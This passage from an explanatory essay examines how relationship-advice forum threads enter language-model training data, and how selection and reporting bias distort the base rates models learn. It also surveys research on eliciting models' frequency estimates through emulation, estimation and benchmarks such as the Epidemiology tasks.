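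Word lists could remove long threads disproportionately if a developer deletes the whole page whenever one listed word appears. Suppose, for illustration, that each comment has a 1% chance of containing such a word. A thread with 10 comments then has about a 10% chance of deletion, and one with 100 comments has about a 63% chance. The filter would delete the most discussed threads most often, along with many about infidelity or sexual coercion, regardless of what the replies recommended. The training data would then include fewer abusive relationships than the forum does, which might partly offset the forum's excess of them, but it would also include less advice on how to respond to abuse.

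### Threads rewritten as exam questions

After the main run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage called midtraining. The midtraining mix lists Reddit data as a separate entry, a dataset called "Reddit To Flashcards" that supplied 5.9 billion tokens, or 5.9% of the mix. That is only about 0.1% of all the text used to train the model, but it may matter more than its size suggests, since Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

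*FlexOlmo* (2025), a paper on another Ai2 project, describes a Reddit collection that was probably the raw material. The researchers took a public archive of Reddit up to March 2023 and joined each post to its highest-scoring direct reply. They dropped posts that were deleted or marked as adult, everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits, and posts by likely bots. Then they searched the remaining posts with queries adapted from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for testing models, and used the results to choose 151 subreddits. Because the collection keeps only the top reply, it leaves out disagreement among commenters, as the official verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole do.

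For Olmo 3, Ai2 had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite pairs of posts and replies as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. Ettinger and colleagues call the source forums "academically-relevant subreddits", which makes r/relationship_advice and r/AmItheAsshole unlikely sources but doesn't rule them out. MMLU has questions on psychology, human sexuality and everyday moral scenarios as well as physics and law, and a search based on those could well turn up advice threads. It isn't known whether any advice threads were among the rewritten posts, so the 5.9% can't be taken as the share of advice text in Olmo 3.

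If advice threads did get in, little of their content would have survived the rewriting. The dataset's 101 million documents average about 58 tokens each, enough for a short question and its options. The thread about the husband who times his wife's shopping might become a question about the name for such behavior, with "coercive control" as the correct option. The model would learn a term and perhaps an attitude towards it, but almost nothing about how often husbands act this way. Because an exam question also needs a correct answer, GPT-4o mini has to mark one side of a disputed judgment as right, so its own norms can enter the text along with the top commenter's.

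Ai2 made the flashcards to raise models' exam scores. In a trial that trained a model on 10 billion tokens, replacing half of the web text with flashcards raised the model's MMLU score by 3 points.

### What developers of closed models disclose

Reddit now charges AI companies for content that crawlers used to collect for free. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) reports that Google agreed in February 2024 to pay 60 million dollars a year for real-time access to Reddit's content. A few months later OpenAI made a similar deal, worth an estimated 70 million dollars a year. Reddit also began to block most automated crawlers in 2024. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped the site more than a hundred thousand times after claiming to have stopped. By August 2025 it had also restricted the Internet Archive's access, to keep AI companies from collecting archived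 threads. As of October 2025, Reddit was preparing to negotiate a new agreement with Google.

A license shows that a company can use Reddit's text, but not how much of it the company trains on, which subreddits that text comes from, or what the company's filters remove. Google could license all of Reddit and discard every thread about relationships, or train on the best ones seven times.

The licenses may also affect how old the threads in training data are. If crawlers can no longer collect new threads, open corpora will contain mostly older ones, while companies with a license can add this year's. Break-up advice seems to have become more common among top comments since 2010, so a model from a company with a license might learn from harsher advice than a model from a company without one. This would depend on how much weight each developer gives to recent text, which the companies with licenses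 don't disclose.

The share of personal-advice text in the leading models' training data is not public. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the developers of many models with downloadable parameters don't reveal their pretraining data either. A researcher could estimate the share for Olmo 3, because Ai2 publishes both the final pretraining mix and the *Dolma 3 Pool*, the more than 9 trillion tokens from which it drew that mix. The pool's web pages are sorted by topic and quality band. Counting the advice threads in both datasets would show whether Ai2's selection made them rarer or more common. The result would hold for only one family of open models, since other developers may have chosen very differently.

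### When a chatbot reads a thread while answering

A forum thread can also affect an answer without being in the training data. Many chatbots can search the web and use some of the pages they find in a reply, which is called retrieval. Retrieval does not change the model's parameters, so the thread affects later conversations only if the chatbot finds it again.

Training and retrieval are easy to confuse. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, once produced a pizza recipe with glue in it. The joke behind it came from a single thread and more likely got in through retrieval, because AI Overviews summarizes pages that a search has found. CJR instead blames the prominence of Reddit in training data.

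Training mixes a thread with billions of other documents, so a single thread rarely has much effect, but when a chatbot retrieves pages to answer a question, a handful of them can dominate the reply. A woman who asks about a husband who times her shopping may get a summary of the three threads that best match her question, all written by people who were alarmed enough to post. The chatbot might then present their situation as the usual one, even if the model had learned accurate base rates in training. But retrieved pages usually come with links, so she can check where the advice came from, which she can't do with what the model learned in training.

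The marketing platform Profound analyzed over a billion citations by ten AI products between mid-September and mid-October 2025. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* reports that Reddit accounted for 6.3% of citations by the AI search engine Perplexity, 2.3% by Google's AI Overviews and 1.2% by ChatGPT. The figures cover every kind of question, and a good deal of Reddit's text is about products and companies. The share could be much higher for questions about partners and relatives, because fewer official sources cover them.

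## How a skewed sample changes the frequencies a model learns

Controlling husbands are probably much more common in forum threads than in marriages. A model that learned about marriage only from a forum could therefore overestimate how common they are. Real models also learn from novels, news and survey reports, so their estimates may be more accurate. Most research on how much these other sources help covers simpler subjects, such as the usual colors of fruit.

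### Why a model learns the frequencies in its text

Suppose a post opens with a wife's complaint about her husband, and in a share q of such posts the next sentence describes controlling behavior. Under the pretraining penalty of −log p, a model that gives this continuation a probability of p has an average penalty of

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probability matches the share in the text. Suppose 38% of posts continue this way, but only 3% of real husbands behave like this. A model that predicts 38% has an average penalty of 0.66, while a model that predicts 3% has an average penalty of 1.35. Training on these posts would push the second model's prediction away from the true rate and toward 38%.

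The probabilities a model learns match the frequencies in its training text exactly only if the model has enough text and enough parameters, but treating the two as equal is a useful approximation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), for example, uses counts from a corpus as a stand-in for the probabilities a model learns from it.

### From real couples to learned shares

The share of a situation in the text depends on how common it is and on how likely each case is to reach the text:

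learned share of A = (true share of A × A's chance of reaching the text) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all situations)

The division makes the learned shares add up to 1, and it means that only relative chances of posting matter. If everyone became twice as likely to post, the top and bottom of the fraction would both double and the learned share would stay the same. Collecting ten times as many threads wouldn't correct the skew either, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the forum's share.

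With two situations, A and B, the formula is simpler in odds (the number of A cases for each B case):

learned odds = true odds × (A's chance of reaching the text ÷ B's chance)

Every further selection step multiplies the odds by another such ratio. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 1,000 couples in a dispute have a controlling partner. Of these 30 couples, 20% post about the dispute, compared with 1% of the other 970. Votes then make the threads about control three times as visible, so crawlers and people who reprint stories pick them up three times as often. Finally, a filter against abusive language deletes half the threads about control and none of the others.

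| Stage (invented figures) | Controlling | Other | Odds | Share controlling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couples in a dispute | 30 | 970 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Posts | 6 | 9.7 | 0.62 | 38% |
| Posts, counted by visibility | 18 | 9.7 | 1.86 | 65% |
| After the filter | 9 | 9.7 | 0.93 | 48% |

Several moderate steps can produce a large skew. Five steps that each doubled the odds of a controlling relationship appearing in the sample would together multiply those odds by 32, raising a 3% share to about 50%. The filter in the example partly offsets the other steps, but the share stays far above 3%, and the offset was unintended because the developer added the filter to remove abusive language.

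The same arithmetic applies to replies. If 40% of replies recommend leaving and votes make those replies three times as visible as the others, they make up 67% of what a model learns from. The model would overestimate how many commenters favor leaving.

### Which base rate an adviser needs

A chatbot should use the base rate among the people who ask it for advice, who are a selected group, rather than the 3% among all couples in a dispute. These people are probably more troubled than couples who settle things between themselves, though asking a chatbot takes less effort and courage than posting to a forum with millions of readers. Suppose that 40% of the couples with a controlling partner ask a chatbot, compared with 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 couples, the chatbot would then get 12 controlling cases and 97 others, so the right base rate would be 11%. A chatbot that used the forum's 38%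 would overestimate the risk more than threefold, and one that used 3% would underestimate it by a slightly larger factor.

A wrong base rate still matters after the user has given some details. Suppose she adds that her husband times her shopping trips, a detail that is eight times as common in messages about controlling partners as in other messages. This multiplies the odds that he is controlling by eight, so a starting probability of 11% rises to about 50%. A starting probability of 38% would rise to 83%, and one of 3% to only 20%. These figures could lead to quite different advice, from asking her more questions to helping her plan a safe exit.

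Each of the three base rates is right for a different use. A bot that drafted replies to new posts on the forum should assume 38%, because it would serve people who post there. A chatbot should answer 3% when a user asks how common controlling partners are among quarreling couples. When a user describes her own marriage, the chatbot should assume 11%. This figure is the hardest to get because no body of text directly records it. Forum threads come from people who post, and surveys mostly describe the general population. The companies that run chatbots have the conversations, but each conversation gives only one partner's account.

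### Undoing the skew with weights

When some groups are more likely than others to appear in a sample, the standard statistical correction is to weight each case by 1 divided by its chance of being included. In the example, each post about a controlling partner would get a weight of 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5, and each of the remaining posts a weight of 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. The 6 posts then count as 30 couples and the 9.7 as 970, which restores the original 3%. A developer could apply these weights by repeating threads in proportion to them, or by scaling the penalty for each thread during training.

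This weighting works only if the developer knows how likely each kind of couple is to post. If the developer thought that 2% of the other couples post, when only 1% do, they would give those posts a weight of 50 and estimate that 5.8% of couples have a controlling partner, almost double the true share. The chance of posting is hard to estimate because it is the number of posts divided by the number of couples in that situation, and the number of couples with a controlling partner is what the developer is trying to find out. A good survey could supply that number, but the developer could also put the survey's results straight into the training data.

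Weighting can't account for people who never post. If 400 of the 970 other couples don't use Reddit, perfect weights for everyone else would give 30 controlling couples out of 600, or 5% instead of the true 3%. Weighting works almost as badly for people who are very unlikely to post. For example, hardly any of the r/relationships posters that Entwistle and colleagues studied were 45 or older. Weighting those few up to their share of the population would make a few hundred people represent most long marriages, so the oddities of a few posts would count heavily.

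Weighting also works only if people who post resemble the people in the same situation who don't. A woman whose husband reads everything on her phone may not dare to write to a forum. If so, the 6 posts describe milder control than occurs in the 24 silent cases, and multiplying them by 5 would give the right number of controlling husbands but understate how controlling they are.

### One frequency for the forum and another for life

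The calculation so far assumes that a model learns a single frequency and applies it everywhere. But pretraining trains a model to predict each token from the text before it, and that text often reveals the source. For example, ages and genders in square brackets suggest a relationship forum, and a sentence about sampling error suggests a survey.

Suppose half of the passages about husbands come from a forum, where 38% describe controlling behavior, and half from survey reports, where 3% do. A model that used one probability for both would do best with 20.5%, for an average penalty of 0.51. Using 38% on forum pages and 3% in survey reports would reduce the average penalty to 0.40. Training therefore favors separate probabilities, as long as the text gives enough clues to tell the sources apart. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes this kind of learning in its formal model,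 which has frequencies for the whole corpus and for each context.

Training data also contains plain statements of frequency. A model can learn from a Pew report that 34% of partnered adults have secretly looked through their partner's phone, whatever the share among husbands in forum posts. But the model may not use that figure when a user writes about her husband. Her message is in the first person, gives one side of a quarrel and ends with a request for advice, so it looks much more like a forum post than a survey report. Even a model that had learned the frequencies of both sources perfectly might respond to her as if she had posted on the forum, and still give the correct statistic if she asked for it.

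Text also contains less direct clues about what is normal. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, point out that people reveal their expectations when they mention an exception. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "both my legs hurt" implies that people have two. Gordon and Schubert used simple patterns like these to classify events, such as eating a sandwich or getting married, by how often they happen. Forum posts must contain many such clues about relationships. A poster who writes that her husband has suddenly started checking her phone implies that he didn't before, and that she finds it strange.

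### What writers leave out

Advice forums are an extreme case of reporting bias, the tendency of text to mention unusual things more often, relative to how common they are, than ordinary ones. This bias affects nearly all text. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, Gordon and Van Durme found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time".

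Their figures for accidents allow a rough estimate of how strong the selection can be, because the true numbers are known.

| Type | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

By this measure a plane crash gets about 2,700 times as much text as a motorcycle crash. The ratio is only rough, because the web text isn't limited to crashes in the United States or in 2006, and a single disaster can produce thousands of mentions. Still, it is much larger than the factor of 20 in the worked example. Newspapers have a similar skew. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes earlier research that compared press coverage of deaths with the real statistics and found too little coverage of every form of disease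 and too much of violence and catastrophes.

Gordon and Van Durme's two main reasons are that people leave out what readers already know and prefer to write about what readers find interesting. Importance can outweigh familiarity, so reports of a forest fire mention the houses it destroyed even when that surprises nobody. The same selection happens within a single forum post. A woman who writes about her husband's surveillance has no reason to add that he made coffee that morning, so a model trained on her post learns about her marriage with most of the ordinary days left out.

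### Do models repeat the bias?

Early evidence suggested that language models made reporting bias worse. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used published statistics to estimate how often events such as blinking and being arrested occur in a person's lifetime. They compared these frequencies with word counts and with the scores of three small models, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from real life was 2.94 for word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were more accurate than word counts on some common actions, such as eating, but overestimated how often rare events such as dying occur.

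The models' errors also reflected their training data. BERT, which was trained partly on Wikipedia and its many biographies of dead people, overestimated how often people die. RoBERTa, which was trained on text from the web, overestimated how often newsworthy events such as murders and arrests happen. However, the researchers measured this by having the models complete sentences such as "The person is ...". A model that fills in "killed" may be correctly predicting what people write after those words, so the test can't distinguish a wrong estimate of how often people are killed from an accurate prediction of text.

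Colors allow a cleaner test, because researchers can ask a model directly what is typical. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects has each of eleven colors. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana", since people don't need to say that a banana is yellow. The small models' answers were closer to the skewed text than to people's judgments. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shapes, materials and sizes, and found that more parameters didn't help among small models. They also give an example of selection, in which the most frequent color of penguins in Wikipedia is blue because a species called the blue penguin has its own article.

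In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) later tried the color test on much larger models. The results for objects with one typical color are the most informative, because writers have the least reason to mention that color.

| Source of the answer | Parameters | Typical color correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts in Google's books | – | 44% |
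| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 40% |
| PaLM, five examples in the prompt | 8 billion | 53% |
| PaLM, five examples in the prompt | 62 billion | 73% |
| PaLM, five examples in the prompt | 540 billion | 81% |
| PaLM, no examples | 540 billion | 53% |

Across all the objects, the larger PaLM models' answers agreed more with people's judgments and slightly less with word counts. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned what words like "most" imply. Writers often put "green" next to "banana", but they rarely write that most bananas are green. If so, the models learned how often a color is mentioned separately from how often it occurs. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the larger models may instead have memorized longer passages that state the typical color.

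In the last two rows of the table, the same model with the same training answered correctly 81% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples and 53% of the time when it didn't. It had evidently learned many colors that it didn't give when asked without the examples. Likewise, a model might have learned the correct base rate for controlling husbands without that affecting its reply to a worried wife.

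These models are old, but frequencies in the training text still affect newer ones. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined color bias in three Llama models and Qwen3-4B when the models put their own internal representations into words. When the frequency gap in the training text was one standard deviation larger, the odds of a biased answer were about six to nine times as high. Yet frequency alone was a poor predictor of which answers would be biased, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper tested a specialized research method, so its results don't show how often these models get colors wrong in ordinary conversation.

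### When more text does not help

Scale helped with colors, but it doesn't fix every omission. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from images and their captions. People who write captions rarely count objects, say which object is to the left of another, mention what is absent, or describe what happened before and after. The researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions in a collection of two billion contain real information about spatial relations.

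A study tested 32 versions of one model type, with different numbers of parameters and amounts of training data. Larger versions were no better at spatial relations or at telling before from after, and only slightly better at negation. They did improve at counting, which captions mention more often. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help, presumably because people leave out the same things in every language.

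Asking people for the missing information worked much better. When annotators described 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, they mentioned something absent in 2% of their captions and what came before or after in 2%. With instructions to include these details, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. In a small follow-up, the researchers trained an existing model further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. Captions written by GPT-4 often got counts and positions wrong, so replacing human writers with a model does not easily solve the problem.

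Some closed models did far better on the same tests. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored about 97% on both spatial relations and time, but only 65% on negation. Because the training data is secret, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the higher scores came from scale alone or from developers deliberately collecting the missing information.

Facts about color, such as bananas being yellow, appear in text less often than one would expect, but a model can still piece them together from many hints. Statements about spatial relations, such as a cup being to the left of a plate, are so rare that a model has little to learn from. Some facts about relationships are probably like colors, since surveys report how many couples divorce and novels describe plenty of dull evenings. Other facts may be almost entirely missing, such as how often someone glances at a partner's phone, feels a little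 guilty, and never thinks of it again. If so, more forum threads won't supply them, but surveying people about them could.

### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

A model might separate what happens from what people write about more easily for some events than for others. An event that never happens has a true share of zero, and multiplying zero by any selection ratio still gives zero. Apart from fiction and figures of speech, even very skewed text should therefore show a model what is impossible. Selection distorts the frequencies of events that do happen, and can make a rare event look common.

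Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, gave five models pairs of sentences and checked whether the more plausible sentence got the higher probability. When the other sentence was mostly impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models were right 93–98% of the time. When it was only unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they were right 74–84% of the time, while people rated the likelier sentence as more plausible in 95% of pairs. The researchers point to reporting bias as one obstacle to learning about common events. The pairs with unlikely sentences were also harder because people's ratings of the two sentences were closer together. All questions about base rates in relationships are of this harder kind, since both a considerate husband and a controlling one are possible, and an adviser has to know which is more common and by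 how much.

Newer base models are no more reliable when the topic of a sentence is misleading. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested dozens of them, including models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. Each pair of sentences differed in only one word, as in "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...". Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

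| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible sentence got the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical) | stamp (off topic) | 95–100% |
| doctor (typical) | medication (on topic) | 86–98% |
| guest (unusual, off topic) | stamp (off topic) | 68–85% |
| guest (unusual, off topic) | medication (on topic) | 17–43% |

In the last row, every model usually gave the impossible sentence the higher probability, because "medication" fits the topic of diseases and "guest" doesn't. Larger models did no better, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored lowest. In a separate family of models with copies saved at different points in training, more training didn't raise the score above chance either. The test used only about 150 English sentences per comparison and one type of impossibility, but a smaller test in Mandarin gave similar results.

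Something similar could happen with advice. Words such as "controlling", "toxic" and "red flag" are on topic in any conversation about a husband and a phone, so a model might give them a high probability even if it had good information about how rarely a glance at a phone is part of a pattern of control.

The probability a model assigns to a sentence may also be a poor measure of what it has learned about the world. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead recorded models' internal activity for pairs of sentences, such as one probable and one improbable. They averaged the differences to get a direction in a model's internal space, then placed new sentences along it. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, a sentence's position along such a direction separated probable, improbable and impossible events at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and often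 much better.

In one of the researchers' examples, all participants said it was possible to stay awake for 5 hours, 53% said 5 days was possible, and 5% said 5 years was. The researchers fitted one statistical model to Gemma 2 9B's sentence probabilities and another to its internal activity, and used each to predict these percentages. The model fitted to sentence probabilities predicted 59%, 63% and 60%, nearly the same for all three durations. The model fitted to internal activity predicted 94%, 67% and 25%. Gemma had learned a good deal about how long people can stay awake that its sentence probabilities didn't show.

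This is the best evidence here that a model can learn how people write and how the world works separately. But telling 5 hours from 5 years is much easier than telling 3% from 11%. The researchers also compared the models with people's judgments, not with measured frequencies. People are poor judges of what goes on in other people's marriages, so a model could perfectly match their intuitions about how common controlling husbands are and still have the base rate wrong.

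## What models believe about how common things are

Lepori and colleagues examined Gemma 2's internals because its sentence probabilities did not reflect much of what it had learned. Most researchers use simpler methods to get frequency estimates from a model, and these methods can produce different estimates for the same model.

Thirty-four percent of partnered American adults say they have secretly searched a partner's phone. A researcher could use three methods to measure how common a model thinks this is. They could ask the model whether a partnered American has ever done it, and read the probability it gives to the word "yes". They could use emulation, having the model answer as a hundred different Americans and counting the yeses. Or they could use estimation, asking the model what percentage of partnered Americans have done it.

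### Why the methods disagree

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) explains the disagreement by separating three distributions that researchers often treat as one. It uses the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

| Distribution | Question it answers | Probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Language | How often do people write "heads" at this point in a text? | Depends on the text |
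| Response | Which single answer is best? | 100% |
| Event | How often does the coin land heads? | 70% |

Guessing heads 100% of the time makes sense if a coin lands heads on 70% of tosses. That guess is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads at random on 70% of tosses is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Pretraining teaches a model the language distribution, which differs from the event distribution because people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Post-training rewards good individual answers, so it pushes the model's word probabilities towards the best response, not the true frequency. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model directly for a percentage, because the best answer to that question is the true percentage. They concede that the percentages models state are often inaccurate. A model that had learned more would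 state better ones, but it would still say "heads" every time when asked to predict a coin toss.

Asking the same question many times and counting the answers doesn't avoid this problem, since the counts only recover the model's word probabilities. Emulation usually adds a description of a person to each prompt, and it works only if the model's answers vary between the described people as much as real people's answers do.

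### Describing a distribution without reproducing it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar failures in newer models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro.

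Describing the 70/30 split was easy because the prompt contained the figures. Jang and colleagues also ran a harder test with 100 questions from Pew's opinion surveys, where GPT-4o had to rely on what it had learned. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for two distributions to match. The average error was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered each question as 100 people of specified race, sex, age, education, income and party, and 0.22 when it estimated the distribution directly. Giving the simulated people the characteristics of Pew's actual respondents didn't make the simulation more accurate.

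The emulated people also varied too little. When the researchers asked the same invented person the same question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. A real person would mostly repeat their answer too, but each description fits many Americans, who disagree with one another.

Other models show the same gap. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models describe human behavior more accurately than they simulate it. Models that described behavior well also tended to simulate it well, which suggests that both tasks draw on the same information. The main exception was models built specifically to imitate human behavior, such as Centaur-70B, which ranked second at simulating and last at describing.

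A model's sampled answers can also mix what it considers ideal with what it considers common. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) compared a model's stated average for something, its stated ideal, and a sampled value. The sample was often shifted from the stated average toward the ideal. In an invented example, a model might say that couples quarrel ten times a month on average and ideally twice, then write about a couple who quarrel seven times a month.

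### The Epidemiology benchmark

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models have learned how common things are in real life. It compares models with ten US data sources, mostly large government surveys, on subjects such as income, health, drug use, household wealth, political views, occupations and arrests. Of its 169 tasks, 75 involve one characteristic, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 combine two to five characteristics with a yes-or-no outcome, such as diabetes by age, sex and income.

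Researchers questioned the models in two ways. For word probabilities, they asked questions such as "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answers. For direct estimates, they asked how probable it was that a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and offered 0%, 100% and, in between, 20 ranges of five percentage points each.

The score for a task is

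100 × (1 − the model's distance from the truth ÷ a baseline's distance from the truth)

and negative results count as zero. The distance is the sum of the gaps between the model's share and the true share for each answer, averaged over the groups in the task. The baseline is an even split between the answers. For the 94 harder tasks, the researchers also tried a constant 0% or 100%, and used whichever baseline was closer to the truth.

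Suppose 20% of a group have a condition and the model's estimate is 35%. Its distance is 0.15 for "yes" plus 0.15 for "no", or 0.30. An even split has a distance of 0.60 and a constant 0% has a distance of 0.40, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.40) = 25.

| Tasks | Best score, word probabilities | Best score, direct question |
|---|---|---|
| One characteristic (75 tasks) | 22 | 41 |
| Two to five characteristics (94 tasks) | 17 | 33 |

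These are the best averages among open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better on 63 of the harder tasks. But giving the correct national average for every group, which requires no knowledge of how groups differ, would have scored 46 on those tasks, and no model clearly beat that. Web access didn't help GPT-4.1 on eleven tasks where it had scored zero. Plečko and colleagues conclude that models don't naturally absorb real-world statistics.

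The word probabilities are weak evidence for this conclusion, because "No" may be the best answer about a single 16-year-old even if the model has learned exactly how many 16-year-olds have used marijuana. The direct questions are a fairer test, and they roughly doubled the scores.

The scoring is also strict when a true share is close to a baseline. If 2% of a group have used a drug and the model chooses the range from 5% to 10%, it is off by only 5.5 points but scores zero. A low score therefore doesn't always mean a large error, though the benchmark does show that these models had learned little about how frequencies vary between groups. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

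### Why a health survey gave a better result

Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026), in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, got a more favorable result with one of the same surveys and one of the same models. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate thousands of fictional adults in Colorado and Mississippi, each with answers to 14 questions from a 2023 federal health survey. Their prompt named the survey and told the models to use what they had learned about it. The models generated 75 people per call and could therefore balance each batch. This makes the method a cross between emulation and estimation.

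The researchers compared the results with the real survey using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap. The average divergence was between 0.022 and 0.046, depending on the model and state. The models reproduced the split between men and women almost perfectly and came close on exercise (0.009). They did worse on heart disease (0.049), diabetes (0.054) and health insurance (0.129), where both models generated far too few uninsured people. They also reproduced the main contrasts between the states, including Colorado's better health, which they slightly exaggerated.

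Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how they measure error. If 20% of people have a condition and a model's estimate is 35%, the divergence is about 0.02, which looks almost perfect. In the worked example above, the same error scored 25 out of 100.

Anderson and colleagues also checked these figures for whole states, while the benchmark's harder tasks require figures for narrow groups. A model that had learned the overall figures but little about how groups differ would do well on the state figures and poorly on the group figures. *Population Fidelity* (2026) found this pattern in other survey questions. Models were more accurate than a prediction that ignored demographics in only 7 of the 164 combinations tested, although they had picked up at least some of the real differences between groups in 134.

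Naming the survey may have helped too, if the models had seen its published results. The models that Plečko and colleagues tested did relatively well on arrests, degrees and occupations, for which the exact figures are on government websites. However, the researchers checked whether memorization explained the scores and found no sign that it did.

An adviser needs to know how common a situation is within particular groups. In Pew's survey, secret phone searches were four times as common among the youngest partnered adults as among the oldest, so a model that had learned only the overall share would be far off for both. The overall figure can also be correct when the figures for groups are wrong. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that errors in the sizes of groups can cancel errors in their averages.

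### Emulation and estimation compared

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested whether post-training affects emulation and estimation differently. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 four-option questions from a September 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality. The models had to reproduce the answers of Americans in general and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

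For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question, and another language model matched these to Pew's options. Base models continued an interview in which the participant had, for example, just said "I am a Democrat." The researchers told post-trained models to answer as a person with that attribute. For estimation, the models gave a percentage for each option.

The table shows the average Wasserstein error. This is the average number of steps respondents would have to move along the four ordered options to turn the model's distribution into the real one. Predicting an even split between the options gives an error of 0.582.

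| Models | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B (post-trained: Olmo 3.1) | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models were better at emulation in all three pairs and for all seven populations. Post-trained models were better at estimation in two pairs, and the 7-billion-parameter pair was nearly tied. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest error, at 0.267.

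The base models are still inaccurate despite their advantage. Olmo 3 32B's base model had an emulation error of 0.274 by total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options, compared with 0.271 for an even split. Emulation beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons across all the base models and populations. Base models often put answers near the right option but get that option's share wrong.

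The two kinds of model also made opposite errors about how much groups differ. The researchers compared the differences between each pair of groups in the models' emulated answers with those among Pew's respondents. A typical base model shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while a typical post-trained model roughly doubled them. Base models were also better at showing which groups differed most. An assistant that exaggerated in the same way about relationships might portray husbands and wives, or young and old couples, as far more different than they are.

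Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training gives a model one main character, the helpful assistant, which then has to play everyone else. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that post-training just makes a model's output less varied. Jang and colleagues found that the error in reproducing stated distributions grew at every stage of OLMo 2's post-training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 for the finished assistant. This suggests that no single stage is responsible for the increase, but it is consistent with both explanations.

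The study covers only one subject, and its models are fairly small because companies don't release the base versions of their best ones. Opinions may also have changed since 2019. More importantly for base rates, the survey questions were mostly about people's opinions, not what had happened to them. Plečko and colleagues found no consistent difference between base and post-trained models on their tasks, so post-trained models' advantage in estimating opinions may not extend to estimating how common events are.

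### Stating one rate and writing as if another held

An assistant might state a base rate correctly and still write as if a different one were true. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) tested this for gender in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, such as engineering or caring for the elderly. They then asked eight models the same questions and, separately, had the models write material for films, podcasts and videos about a person in each role.

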